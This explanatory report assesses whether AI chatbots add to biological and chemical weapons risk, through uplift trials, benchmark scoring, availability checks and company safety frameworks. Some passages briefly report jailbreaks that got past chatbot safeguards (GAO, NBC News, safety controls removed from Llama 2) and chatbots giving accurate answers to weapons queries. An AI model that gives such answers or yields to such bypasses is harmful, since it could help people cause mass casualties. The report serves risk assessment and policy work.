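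Models can also work out the same answer when it isn't written anywhere. Four good students given a new algebra problem will all get the same solution because they use the same method, even though the solution appears in no textbook. Similarly, several chatbots could combine facts from many papers and reach the same unpublished conclusion. Their agreement would then show that the conclusion can be derived from the models' training data, but not that a person could look it up.

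The best evidence that information is public is the source itself. A company that says an answer contained only public information could give a trusted reviewer, in confidence, a list of where each part can be found. If some steps have no source, the reviewer will learn that the answer went beyond public information, which matching answers from other products could not show. Even if every part has a source, the answer might still be harmful.

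### Would one company's fix make a difference?

When several products answer the same dangerous question, fixing one still leaves people able to get the answer from the others. How much this matters depends on whether the products' safeguards fail independently or for a shared reason.

Suppose someone asks four products the same dangerous question, and each has a 20% chance of answering. If the products fail independently, the chance that at least one answers is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If all four share exactly the same weakness, they either all answer or all refuse, so the chance is 20%.

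| | Independent failures | Wholly shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| At least one product answers | 59% | 20% |
| All four products answer | 0.16% | 20% |
| At least one answers after one company fixes its product completely | 49% | 20% |
| At least one answers after all four companies halve their failure rate | 34% | 10% |

Varied safeguards are therefore worse than identical ones with the same failure rate at stopping someone who needs only one answer, because each product gives that person another chance. A fix by one company achieves little in either case. But when products share a weakness, companies may be able to share the remedy too. If they tell each other about a jailbreak that works on all their products, each can block it. When failures are independent, each company has to find its own product's weaknesses.

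If all four products answer, a shared weakness becomes more likely, since four independent failures at 20% each would be very rare. But each product may instead fail much more than 20% of the time. GAO got past the safeguards of all four products it tested, and that result alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

One company's fix can still help when several products give the same answer. NBC News used a jailbreak that worked on several OpenAI models but not on the rival products it tested, so OpenAI could have blocked most of that route by itself, except in copies of its open-weight models that people had already downloaded. A company whose model runs under several brands can fix all of them by changing the model. If one product is much more capable than the rest, blocking it may leave only worse answers available.

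Someone acting on impulse may give up after one product refuses, but a determined person will keep trying others. BioTIER suggests that little would hold a determined person back, since the most permissive model it tested answered nearly all the dangerous prompts. Improving the strictest product would have made almost no difference to that person.

### Does it mean that no single company is responsible?

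If rival chatbots would give the same dangerous answer, a company can fairly argue that its own chatbot's answer adds less risk, but that doesn't settle who is responsible for it. A shop that sells alcohol to a twelve-year-old can't excuse itself by saying that the shop next door would have sold it too. If that excuse worked for one shop, it would work for both, and neither would be responsible for a sale that either could have refused.

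Some companies have written a version of this argument into their safety frameworks, the policies that set out how they will handle severe risks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

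Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar provision in 2025. The rationale was that Anthropic would add little to a serious risk that another developer had already created. Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards for this reason, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

There is a reasonable case for such provisions. If a rival's product already gives a dangerous answer, refusing to give it may prevent little harm while blocking students and researchers. Strict refusals might even send customers to a less careful company.

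Companies that measure risk relative to competitors could lower their standards step by step. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, written for the nonprofit SaferAI. They found that several measure risk this way and warned that it could weaken standards collectively over time. Suppose the industry's products refuse 95% of dangerous questions. One company launches a product that refuses 90%, a second follows with 85%, and a third with 80%. Each can say it has added only a little to the existing risk, but the share of dangerous questions that the weakest product answers has risen from 5% to 20%.

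OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival would stop it from leading this decline, but not from following closely. The condition about overall risk protects better, provided the company measures risk against the original level, not the rival's latest release. Outsiders would need to see that calculation to know whether the company had kept its promise.

Common rules would reduce the pressure to follow a careless rival, because that rival would have to meet the same standard. Existing law only partly provides such rules. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework meeting specified criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. But these fines do little to stop a company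 from relaxing its safeguards if its own framework allows it.

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and the results ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%. This suggests that a common standard could require considerably more than most companies had promised, using only commitments that at least one company had already made. The scores measure written commitments, not how well the safeguards work.

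Common rules also have drawbacks. If every product had to refuse the same questions, a researcher blocked by one could no longer turn to another. In 2024, Zeff and Germain raised a related worry that the industry was quietly settling on the same sanitized answers. And if every company had to use the same filter, a single jailbreak could defeat them all. Regulators could avoid that by setting a minimum result on a confidential test and a limit on refusals of harmless questions, then letting each company decide how to meet them. They would have much less influence over developers outside their jurisdiction, and almost none over open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

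## Whether public availability makes an answer harmless

When a tester publishes a chatbot's answer to a weapons question, someone usually replies that the information was public anyway. In January 2024 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, concluded that chatbots in general did not significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon, because they gave no information beyond what was already on the internet. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) quoted the commission in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* to support their own similar conclusion.

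The argument has three steps:

1. The information is already public.
2. A determined person would find it.
3. So the chatbot adds nothing.

The first two statements can both be true while the third is false.

### Harris and Zuckerberg, September 2023

Senators heard both sides of this argument on September 13, 2023, at a mostly closed meeting about AI to which Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had invited more than 20 technology executives and advocates. One guest was Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against the harms of technology. He said his team had spent $800 and a few hours removing the safety controls from Llama 2, an open-weight model made by Meta, and that the model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that anyone could find that information on the internet.

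This account comes from Zakrzewski, Lima and DiMolfetta (2023), a Washington Post story reprinted by the Press Herald. Two people familiar with the meeting described the exchange anonymously, and Meta declined to comment. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims*, a partly machine-written summary of a later Politico story, gives a more dramatic version. In it, Zuckerberg finds the same information with a Google search and people in the room burst out laughing, but the Post's story mentions neither detail.

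In both versions, neither man gave the senators enough evidence to settle the matter. Harris needed an expert to confirm that the instructions were right, and Zuckerberg needed to show that someone without Llama 2 could get just as far. Even a successful search during the meeting would have shown only that some information on the subject was online.

They were also arguing about different things. Harris objected that anyone could remove the safeguards from a model Meta had given away. His objection would hold even if this answer were worthless, because people could also remove the safeguards from a later model that knows more.

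### "The information is already public"

"Public" can mean the first result of a web search, a chapter in a library book, an article behind a paywall, or facts scattered across 30 papers. A company that calls an answer public rarely says which it means.

Some relevant knowledge may not be public in any of these senses. Two months before Schumer's meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Senate that certain steps in making biological weapons required knowledge that "can't be found on Google or in textbooks", and that this helped to keep people safe (Kasperowicz, 2023, *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns*).

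Amodei and the commission could both have been right. Chatbots at the time may have given only public information because they could supply the easy parts but not the hard ones. A better model could supply the hard parts too, so a finding that one model's answers are public doesn't carry over to its successors. The commission limited its conclusion to the time of writing.

Outsiders couldn't check Amodei's claim either. He based it on a six-month study with biosecurity experts, but Anthropic declined to discuss the findings of its expert testing with the news site Semafor. One of the testers, Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific, did tell Semafor that the results had worried him (*Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2023).

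### "A determined person would find it"

Information can be public without being much use to a particular person, who still has to find it, understand it, decide whether to trust it and put it together. People pay accountants for help with tax law, for example, even though it is public.

A person claiming citizenship of the country their great-grandmother left could fail at any stage, even if every law, form and record they need is public.

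| What they have to do | What could stop them |
|---|---|
| Find the information | The old law survives only in a scanned government gazette, and they don't know its title |
| Understand it | The law is in legal language, in a language they don't read |
| Trust it | Two websites give different cutoff dates |
| Put it together | One certificate expires before the next arrives, so the order matters |

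Small difficulties add up over a long task. If a task needs ten pieces of information and someone has a 90% chance of getting each one right, they will get all ten right about 35% of the time. If a helper raises the chance to 98% for each piece, they will succeed about 82% of the time. The helper has more than doubled the success rate without revealing a single secret. (This assumes that the pieces are independent and that one mistake ruins the result.)

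The word "determined" also makes the premise hard to test. If someone searches for a month and fails, a defender of the premise can reply that the searcher wasn't determined enough. A claim that a second-year biology student would find the information within two weeks could be proved wrong.

The premise has some historical support. According to Semafor, Senator Dianne Feinstein pushed to outlaw bomb recipes on the internet after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. Congress eventually banned sharing them in narrow circumstances, but the law seemingly had little effect. Suppressing one copy of a text achieves little once many are in circulation. But a chatbot is more than another copy, because users can ask it what a sentence means or what to do when something goes wrong.

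### "So the chatbot adds nothing"

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it treated the model's ability to help with public information as a risk in itself. Its safety report warned that GPT-4 could produce public but hard-to-find information, shorten the user's research and make the result understandable to a non-expert. OpenAI also judged that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough for someone to acquire a weapon.

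Anthropic made a similar case in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). It described the internet as cluttered with contradictory and misleading information and pointed out that a website can't help someone who gets stuck partway through an unfamiliar process.

GAO's covert test of 2026 is the best-known recent example of this kind of help. Each fact may have been on a map or in a manual, but the chatbots combined them into plans with specific targets, locations, timing and methods. Nothing in GAO's summary suggests that the agency timed anyone doing the same work without a chatbot, so although the "hours" it reports were measured, the "weeks or months" they replaced look more like an estimate. The time saved could also differ for biology, which GAO did not test.

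Saving time matters because a plotter may give up or get caught before finishing. Suppose the chance of that is 5% each week. If the research takes 12 weeks, the plotter has a 54% chance of completing it. If a chatbot cuts the research to one week, the chance is 95%.

However, Peppin and colleagues stress that getting information is only an early step, followed by getting materials, doing the laboratory work and releasing the result. If those later steps take another year at the same weekly risk, the plot's chance of surviving to the end is 3.8% without the chatbot and 6.6% with it. The chatbot still multiplies the chance by about 1.8, but it now adds about 3 percentage points instead of 41. The same chatbot can therefore seem alarming or trivial when people cite only the ratio or the difference.

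A chatbot can also set its user back, because a beginner is unlikely to notice a fluently worded mistake and may waste weeks that a good textbook would have saved.

The third step is sometimes correct, as when the first page of search results explains something as clearly and accurately as the chatbot does. But someone has to compare the two before relying on that step.

### How to check availability

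The most direct check is a timed search, in which someone pursues the same goal without a chatbot. The searcher should have a similar background to the user the tester is worried about, and about as much time as the tester spent with the chatbot. They should turn off the AI summaries that many search engines now show, or they will be using a chatbot unintentionally. Judges should then score both results on the same scales without knowing which came from the chatbot.

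Anthropic has run a version of this in its own trials. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefense experts graded the plans against a rubric, and the group with Claude scored much higher. A newspaper shouldn't ask volunteers to write a weapons plan, but a specialist could choose a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty and have several students search for how to do it.

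Readers can easily conclude too much from failed searches. Even if ten searchers all fail, the success rate among similar people could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A two-day limit also reveals little about what someone could find in two months, and a volunteer may give up sooner than someone with a grievance. Testers can reduce that last problem by paying a bonus for success.

Testers should also make the comparison fair by matching their most alarming transcript with the best of many searches, or a typical transcript with a typical search.

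A specialist can check how much of a chatbot's answer is public by splitting it into separate claims and looking for a published source for each. The specialist should also report how many sources were needed and how hard they were to get. Suppose the specialist finds sources for 18 of 20 claims, spread over 14 documents, five of them behind paywalls. A company could truthfully say that 90% of the answer was public, but it would not seem that way to someone who spent an afternoon looking for it online.

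Tracing a chatbot's answer to public sources makes the information look easier to find than it is, because the specialist already has the answer and can search for exact terms that a beginner may not know exist. If a claim can't be traced, the model may have worked out something new or made it up, so the specialist also has to judge whether the claim is true. Checking the sources' dates helps too, since a page that appeared after the model's release may itself contain chatbot text.

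For each item the searchers failed to deliver, the tester should note whether they never found it, misunderstood it, didn't trust it, or failed to connect it with the rest. The tester can then see whether the chatbot supplied what was missing. In the citizenship example, the searcher might find nine of the 12 documents and not notice that one certificate expires. If the chatbot lists all 12 but gives the wrong cutoff date, its answer is more complete, but the application still fails.

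For a hazardous topic, the record would list the obstacles and how to get past them, so testers should publish only the number of items in each category. The record also can't show whether the searcher would have got past an obstacle by asking a friend or trying again the next week.

The checks are most useful together. If the specialist traces every claim but the searchers find only a few, the information is public but hard to find, a situation OpenAI described in 2023. If the searchers quickly find everything, the company has a strong defense.

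### What real users show

These checks measure what a chatbot could add, not whether chatbots have helped people who meant harm. Finding that out requires studying real users and asking separately whether they sought help, whether they received it and whether it made them more capable.

The Wall Street Journal's July 2026 investigation found that hundreds of ChatGPT users had asked about poisons or biological weapons. It is good evidence that people sought help and that some received it. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries were about poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*), which gives a rather different picture from headlines about bioweapons. Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter.

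The public can't see the exchanges. No published account describes an attack by any of these users, and some users may have been curious, writing a thriller or testing the safeguards. According to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), it is unclear whether similar prompts at other companies came from people with malicious intent or from testers. The figure of "hundreds" also leaves out anyone OpenAI failed to notice.

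OpenAI did not notify the authorities when it suspended the accounts, and US law did not require it to. The company told the Journal that it refers queries to law enforcement when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. Presumably it decided these were not, but outsiders can't tell how carefully it reviewed them. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's internal risk rating in the fall of 2025, although employees had kept finding problematic responses after the model's release.

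These users could have tried a search engine but asked ChatGPT instead, which suggests they expected it to be easier, though many people now ask a chatbot about almost everything. Asking ChatGPT also gave OpenAI a chance to notice them, whereas a publisher doesn't know who is reading its chemistry books. A chatbot that answers dangerous questions might therefore make some plots easier to carry out but also easier to detect, though only if the company reviews the conversations and acts on them.

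Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots. He cites a New York Times report that members of the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, followed its advice, practiced a great deal and then used the motorcycles in an attack. Pearl says a good book on motocross would probably have helped them too. He may be right, but nobody has tested whether they would have found, read and trusted such a book.

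**Researchers using Claude.** Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five biological cases, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such misuse is.

The people in the biological cases were scientists. Volz reports in the New York Times story *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that they got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. In May 2026, one of them asked Claude for help with a grant application for experiments to make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. Anthropic could tell that a military research institute would carry out the work, but not whether the aim was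 a weapon. According to WDBO, a Florida radio station, Anthropic said its systems blocked the request.

Someone in that case sought help and apparently didn't get it, so the case can't show that Claude made anyone more capable. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before publication, called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. His claim is stronger than Anthropic's, since the company said it could not determine whether the research was legitimate.

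The grant application also shows a gap in the argument that publicly available information is harmless. University libraries have advice on writing persuasive proposals, and a trained virologist has little need for a chatbot to find basic facts, but the scientist wanted to save labor. Tracing the chatbot's answers to their sources would classify nearly all such help as public, even if it helped a dangerous project get funded sooner.

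In November 2025, the Anti-Terrorism Squad in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested three men, including a 35-year-old doctor, over an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Inc. cites the case as a sign that criminals already use AI for this purpose, and repeats an Indian Express report that officials recovered evidence from the doctor's ChatGPT history.

*Indago Assessment Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), circulated by WaterISAC, a security network for water utilities, reports that he was following detailed instructions from a handler and researched with search engines as well as ChatGPT. He also had a medical education. The case is therefore at least as consistent with the claim that a determined person will find the information elsewhere as with the claim that chatbots make people more dangerous.

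It isn't clear how far he had got. ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* reported that in the days after the arrests, the police were still trying to establish how pure the substance was and how the men planned to use it. These accounts don't include what he asked ChatGPT or whether it answered. Investigators who have the chat history could compare its dates with those of his web searches and the handler's messages. If he took problems to ChatGPT that his other sources hadn't solved, and then changed what he was doing, that would be evidence that ChatGPT had helped him. If he only asked it to repeat information he already had, the handler mattered more.

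## Measuring whether chatbots help people do more than the internet does

A chat history might show whether ChatGPT helped the doctor in Gujarat, but finding out whether chatbots help such people in general requires a controlled trial that compares people who have a chatbot with people who have only the internet. Researchers assign people to the two groups at random and give everyone the same task. Graders then score the results without knowing which group produced them.

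Each precaution rules out another explanation for the results. People who chose the chatbot might be better with computers. A grader who knows that a plan came from a chatbot may be too impressed by it or too suspicious of it. In every such trial, however, participants can tell whether they have a chatbot, which may affect how hard they try.

### Two ways to state uplift

Researchers can state uplift as a difference or as a ratio:

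difference = success rate with a chatbot − success rate with only the internet

ratio = success rate with a chatbot / success rate with only the internet

These invented figures show how far apart the two can be.

| Task | Internet only | With a chatbot | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking a decent loaf | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 1.3 |
| Building a playable violin | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 5 |

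If 1,000 people try each task, the chatbot leads to 200 extra loaves but only four extra violins, even though a journalist could accurately report that it makes people five times as likely to build a violin. Four extra successes would matter a great deal if the task were building a weapon that could kill thousands, so a small difference isn't always reassuring. Readers need the success rates with and without the chatbot, and some idea of how many people would try.

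Some studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds are the number of successes for each failure, so if the success rate rises from 50% to 80%, the odds rise from 1 to 4. The odds ratio is 4, although the success rate is only 1.6 times as high. When success is rare, the two ratios are almost the same.

A chatbot can also make people worse at a task. *Uplift* is an awkward word for that, which is one reason *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main term.

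### RAND's 2024 study

RAND published an early trial in 2024, in which 15 small teams planned biological attacks on paper. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND randomly assigned the teams to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a chatbot. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). If chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time.

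People often cited the result as evidence that chatbots added nothing, but 15 teams were too few to show that. One unusually good or bad team can move the average a long way, and only a very large effect would stand out.

The scoring was also a problem because graders judged whether a whole plan was viable. A serious mistake at the start makes a plan unviable, so a chatbot could have improved most of a team's later steps without raising its score much. Separate scores for each stage would have shown any such improvement.

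RAND also didn't name the chatbots it tested. Gupta and colleagues write that the study assessed GPT-4, but readers can't confirm that or repeat the test from RAND's own report. The models dated from the summer of 2023, and the teams used public versions that sometimes refused to help. The study therefore measured what people could get from those products with the safeguards on, and provides little evidence about the underlying models.

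OpenAI published a similar study the same year. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the study tested 50 experts with PhDs and 50 students and found at most a mild, non-significant gain in accuracy from GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. The experts used a version that was less likely to refuse, which may explain part of their larger gain.

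### 153 beginners in a laboratory

A written plan doesn't show whether its author could carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes how the nonprofit Active Site tested this by putting 153 beginners in a laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten or fewer participants.

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks, which ranged from using a pipette accurately to producing a harmless virus. Together, the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and let them choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

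Seventy-six people had only the internet, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked. The other 77 could also use any current model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Participants submitted samples under code names. Two couriers collected the samples, and staff mixed the two groups' work before grading it.

The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

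| Outcome | With chatbots | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (about 0.97 to 1.60) |
| A "typical" task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The chatbot group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but a difference of one person is too small to be meaningful. A larger share of the chatbot group succeeded at growing cells, and they did so about six days sooner on average, though the difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059).

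Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, that gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because excluding people after they have been randomly assigned can make the groups differ in other ways, and comparing the groups on several tasks makes it more likely that at least one will show a gap by chance.

The estimate for a typical task comes from a statistical model that combines results from all five. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and its interval still includes 1, which would mean no effect. (Its upper end matches that of the main outcome by coincidence.)

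The best sign that chatbots helped is people's partial progress on the tasks. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of these, a larger share of the chatbot group than of the comparison group completed the step. The steps aren't independent, since anyone who reaches the fifth has passed the first four, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Allowing for that, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that chatbots helped people get further.

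### What a null result leaves open

A finding of "no significant difference" can still leave room for a large effect. On the main outcome, the interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 better.

The trial was imprecise because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them. They calculated afterwards that, given how few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, such as a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. To detect a rise from 5% to 10% reliably, researchers would need about 430 people in each group.

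The trial is still evidence against mid-2025 models having a large effect on beginners like these, though a modest effect remains possible. Its planners had considered a gain of about 22 points realistic, but that is well outside the plausible range.

The result also surprised experts and skilled forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome: 30 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed with only the internet and 27% with chatbots. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, but their group was so small that this could be partly chance.

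The result changed the forecasters' view of the danger only slightly. They had estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the result, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 5% succeeded without chatbots and 25% with them, they raised it to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would therefore roughly double their original estimate, presumably because an outbreak also depends on people's motives, their materials and whether anyone stops them.

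### Computer tasks and written plans

A trial published the same month seems to point the other way. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, in some cases for up to 13 hours. Those with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

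The 4.16 may be an odds ratio, since the paper's largest reported rise on any single test is about fourfold, and an average can't exceed the largest result. If so, the success rate rose less than fourfold. For example, an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise a 20% success rate to 51%.

Zhang and colleagues also compared beginners who had chatbots with experts who didn't, and the beginners did better on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the beginners had ample time. Some of the beginners also had experience evaluating language models, which most people lack.

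Amazon ran a much larger trial of a model it had not yet released. Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, had 527 non-experts write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group used only the internet, another used the model from the start, and a third wrote a plan with the internet on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Four to six specialists graded each plan without knowing whether the model had helped.

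The researchers decided in advance what would count as "material" uplift. On at least one measure, the model had to improve both new and revised plans by a statistically significant amount, and by at least 10% of the scale. Only the radiological plans met this test. Amazon then added safeguards and reported that the model no longer reached the threshold.

The biological plans showed the least sign of uplift. In the chemical plans, the model helped revise the practical side of an attack but did not help with the science. Because the rule was strict, a finding of "no material uplift" could still include a small improvement, or a real one that appeared in only one of the two comparisons.

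The comparison of revised plans is also flawed, because no group spent a second day revising with only the internet. Almost any plan improves with another day's work, so some of the improvement probably had nothing to do with the model. The missing comparison would tend to exaggerate uplift, which makes the negative results for biology a little more convincing.

Amazon's results show how demonstrations can mislead. Specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases and 19% of the biological ones, but neither set of plans showed material uplift. A journalist who published a few of those conversations, along with an expert's sincere praise, would have given readers the wrong idea of how much difference the model made.

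Trials with experts are less common. Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, includes one in which biologists wrote a virology protocol. Those with the model scored 0.64 on average, and those with only the internet scored 0.37, but none of the protocols was fully workable.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. With a computer problem, people can copy the question into the chatbot and copy out the answer. In the laboratory, beginners have to work out what has gone wrong, describe it to the chatbot, and carry out its suggestions by hand. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* draws the same contrast and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. Writing a plan is somewhere in between, because the writer never learns whether the plan would have failed.

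The results also depend on the participants' skill. Beginners have more to learn, but experts can make better use of the answers, so a trial on beginners can't show how much a chatbot would help a trained biologist move into an unfamiliar field.

People also have to know how to use a chatbot. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the models often scored higher working alone than beginners did with the models' help, so some beginners must have ignored good answers or made them worse. Participants in the Active Site trial had four hours of training in using chatbots, but 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture for the chatbot to examine. Participants who used chatbots more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, though people who are struggling may ask more questions, which could hide a benefit from heavier use.

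A trial run with safeguards on may find no uplift because the chatbot refused requests, and one good jailbreak could make that finding obsolete. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, however, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite safeguards.

Models also change faster than researchers can test them. Four new leading models launched during the Active Site trial, according to a co-author's essay on the trial published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. The results came out the following February, and by late 2026 the models used in the trial were more than a year old.

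The METR essay proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker written tests that companies give each new model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but the author considers skilled staff harder to find than money. Trials on experts would be even harder to run, because there are fewer experts to recruit and no agreed way to score work that nobody has done before.

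### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many people who doubt that chatbots are dangerous argue that laboratory biology depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn from a teacher and through repeated failure, and that a chatbot can supply only words.

Brent and McKelvey argue that this confidence is misplaced and has led to flawed safety assessments. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and past efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses. From these cases they identify the elements that make such projects succeed, and argue that a chatbot can put those elements into words. After conversations with three models from 2024, they concluded that chatbots could already guide a motivated user.

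The Norwegian case shows that an amateur can get through difficult practical work. But it is a single success, and nobody knows how many people tried something similar and gave up. The amateur also succeeded years before today's chatbots existed. If his case is typical, tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than the skeptics believe, and chatbots add less than Brent and McKelvey fear.

Like other tests in which experts ask the questions, their conversations with the models cannot show that a chatbot can replace practical experience. Showing that requires people without such experience to follow the chatbot's instructions, as the participants in the Active Site trial did.

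The skeptics can cite that trial's low success rates. Participants in both groups also named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any chatbot. The researchers suggest that people learn some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, better from watching than from reading. Over the weeks, participants with chatbots came to rate them as less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

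The details fit the skeptics' view less well. Growing cells was thought to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it, far more than the researchers had expected. Participants had much more trouble assembling DNA, partly because the chatbots often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A better model could correct these factual errors without improving anyone's hands-on skills.

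The virologists' forecasts also complicate the skeptics' case. The virologists predicted far more success than the beginners had, even though people with years of laboratory experience might be expected to stress how hard the work is to learn. Tacit knowledge probably slows beginners down, but the trial gives much less reason to think that it will keep doing so as models improve, or that it would stop someone with laboratory training.

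### What expert-level scores on virology questions mean

The virology questions on which GPT-6 Astra scored about 56% come from the Virology Capabilities Test, which companies often cite. Virologists wrote the questions, which are about laboratory problems. Each one describes an experiment, sometimes with a picture, and gives four to ten statements about it. A model gets the point only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. OpenAI reports that 36 experts averaged 22.1%.

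This way of scoring magnifies differences in accuracy. Suppose every question had five statements and each judgment were independent. Someone who judged 74% of the statements correctly would get all five right on 22% of the questions, about the same as the experts, while someone who judged 89% correctly would do so on 56%, about the same as Astra. A gap of 15 percentage points in accuracy would make one score two and a half times the other.

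Small gaps between models' scores mean very little. Astra scored 55.8% in OpenAI's run, or 63.1% if its refusals count as correct, and 57.8% in SecureBio's run, which left refusals out. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's old version of the test (59% to 56%) but lower on an updated one (55% to 59%).

A high score shows that a model has extensive specialized knowledge, including some about problems that rarely appear in textbooks. A scientist who can describe a failed experiment precisely could probably get good advice from such a model. This is a change from a few years ago, when companies could cite scores below the experts' as evidence that their models posed little risk.

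But in the test, virologists have already noticed the problem, described it in the right terms and narrowed the explanations to a short list. A beginner lacks the knowledge to do this. Someone whose cells have died, for example, may not know which of the last 30 things they did was relevant. The questions also cover virology in general, so a high score doesn't measure how well a model could help with a weapon.

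In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on such questions, even within their own specialties. It was one of the models available in the Active Site trial that summer, when beginners with chatbots completed the core tasks no more often than those without.

### How companies turn the evidence into ratings

OpenAI and Anthropic each use two main levels to rate a model's biological and chemical risk. Both published new ratings in September 2026, OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic for Claude Mythos 5.1.

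| Level | Whom the model could help | What it could help them do | September 2026 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI "High" | Novices | Create a known severe threat | Treated as reached |
| OpenAI "Critical" | Experts, or no one if the model can work alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat | Not reached |
| Anthropic "CB-1" | People with basic technical training | Make or obtain a known type of weapon, and use it | Treated as reached |
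| Anthropic "CB-2" | Well-resourced teams | Develop a new weapon without one of the few world-leading specialists | Not reached |

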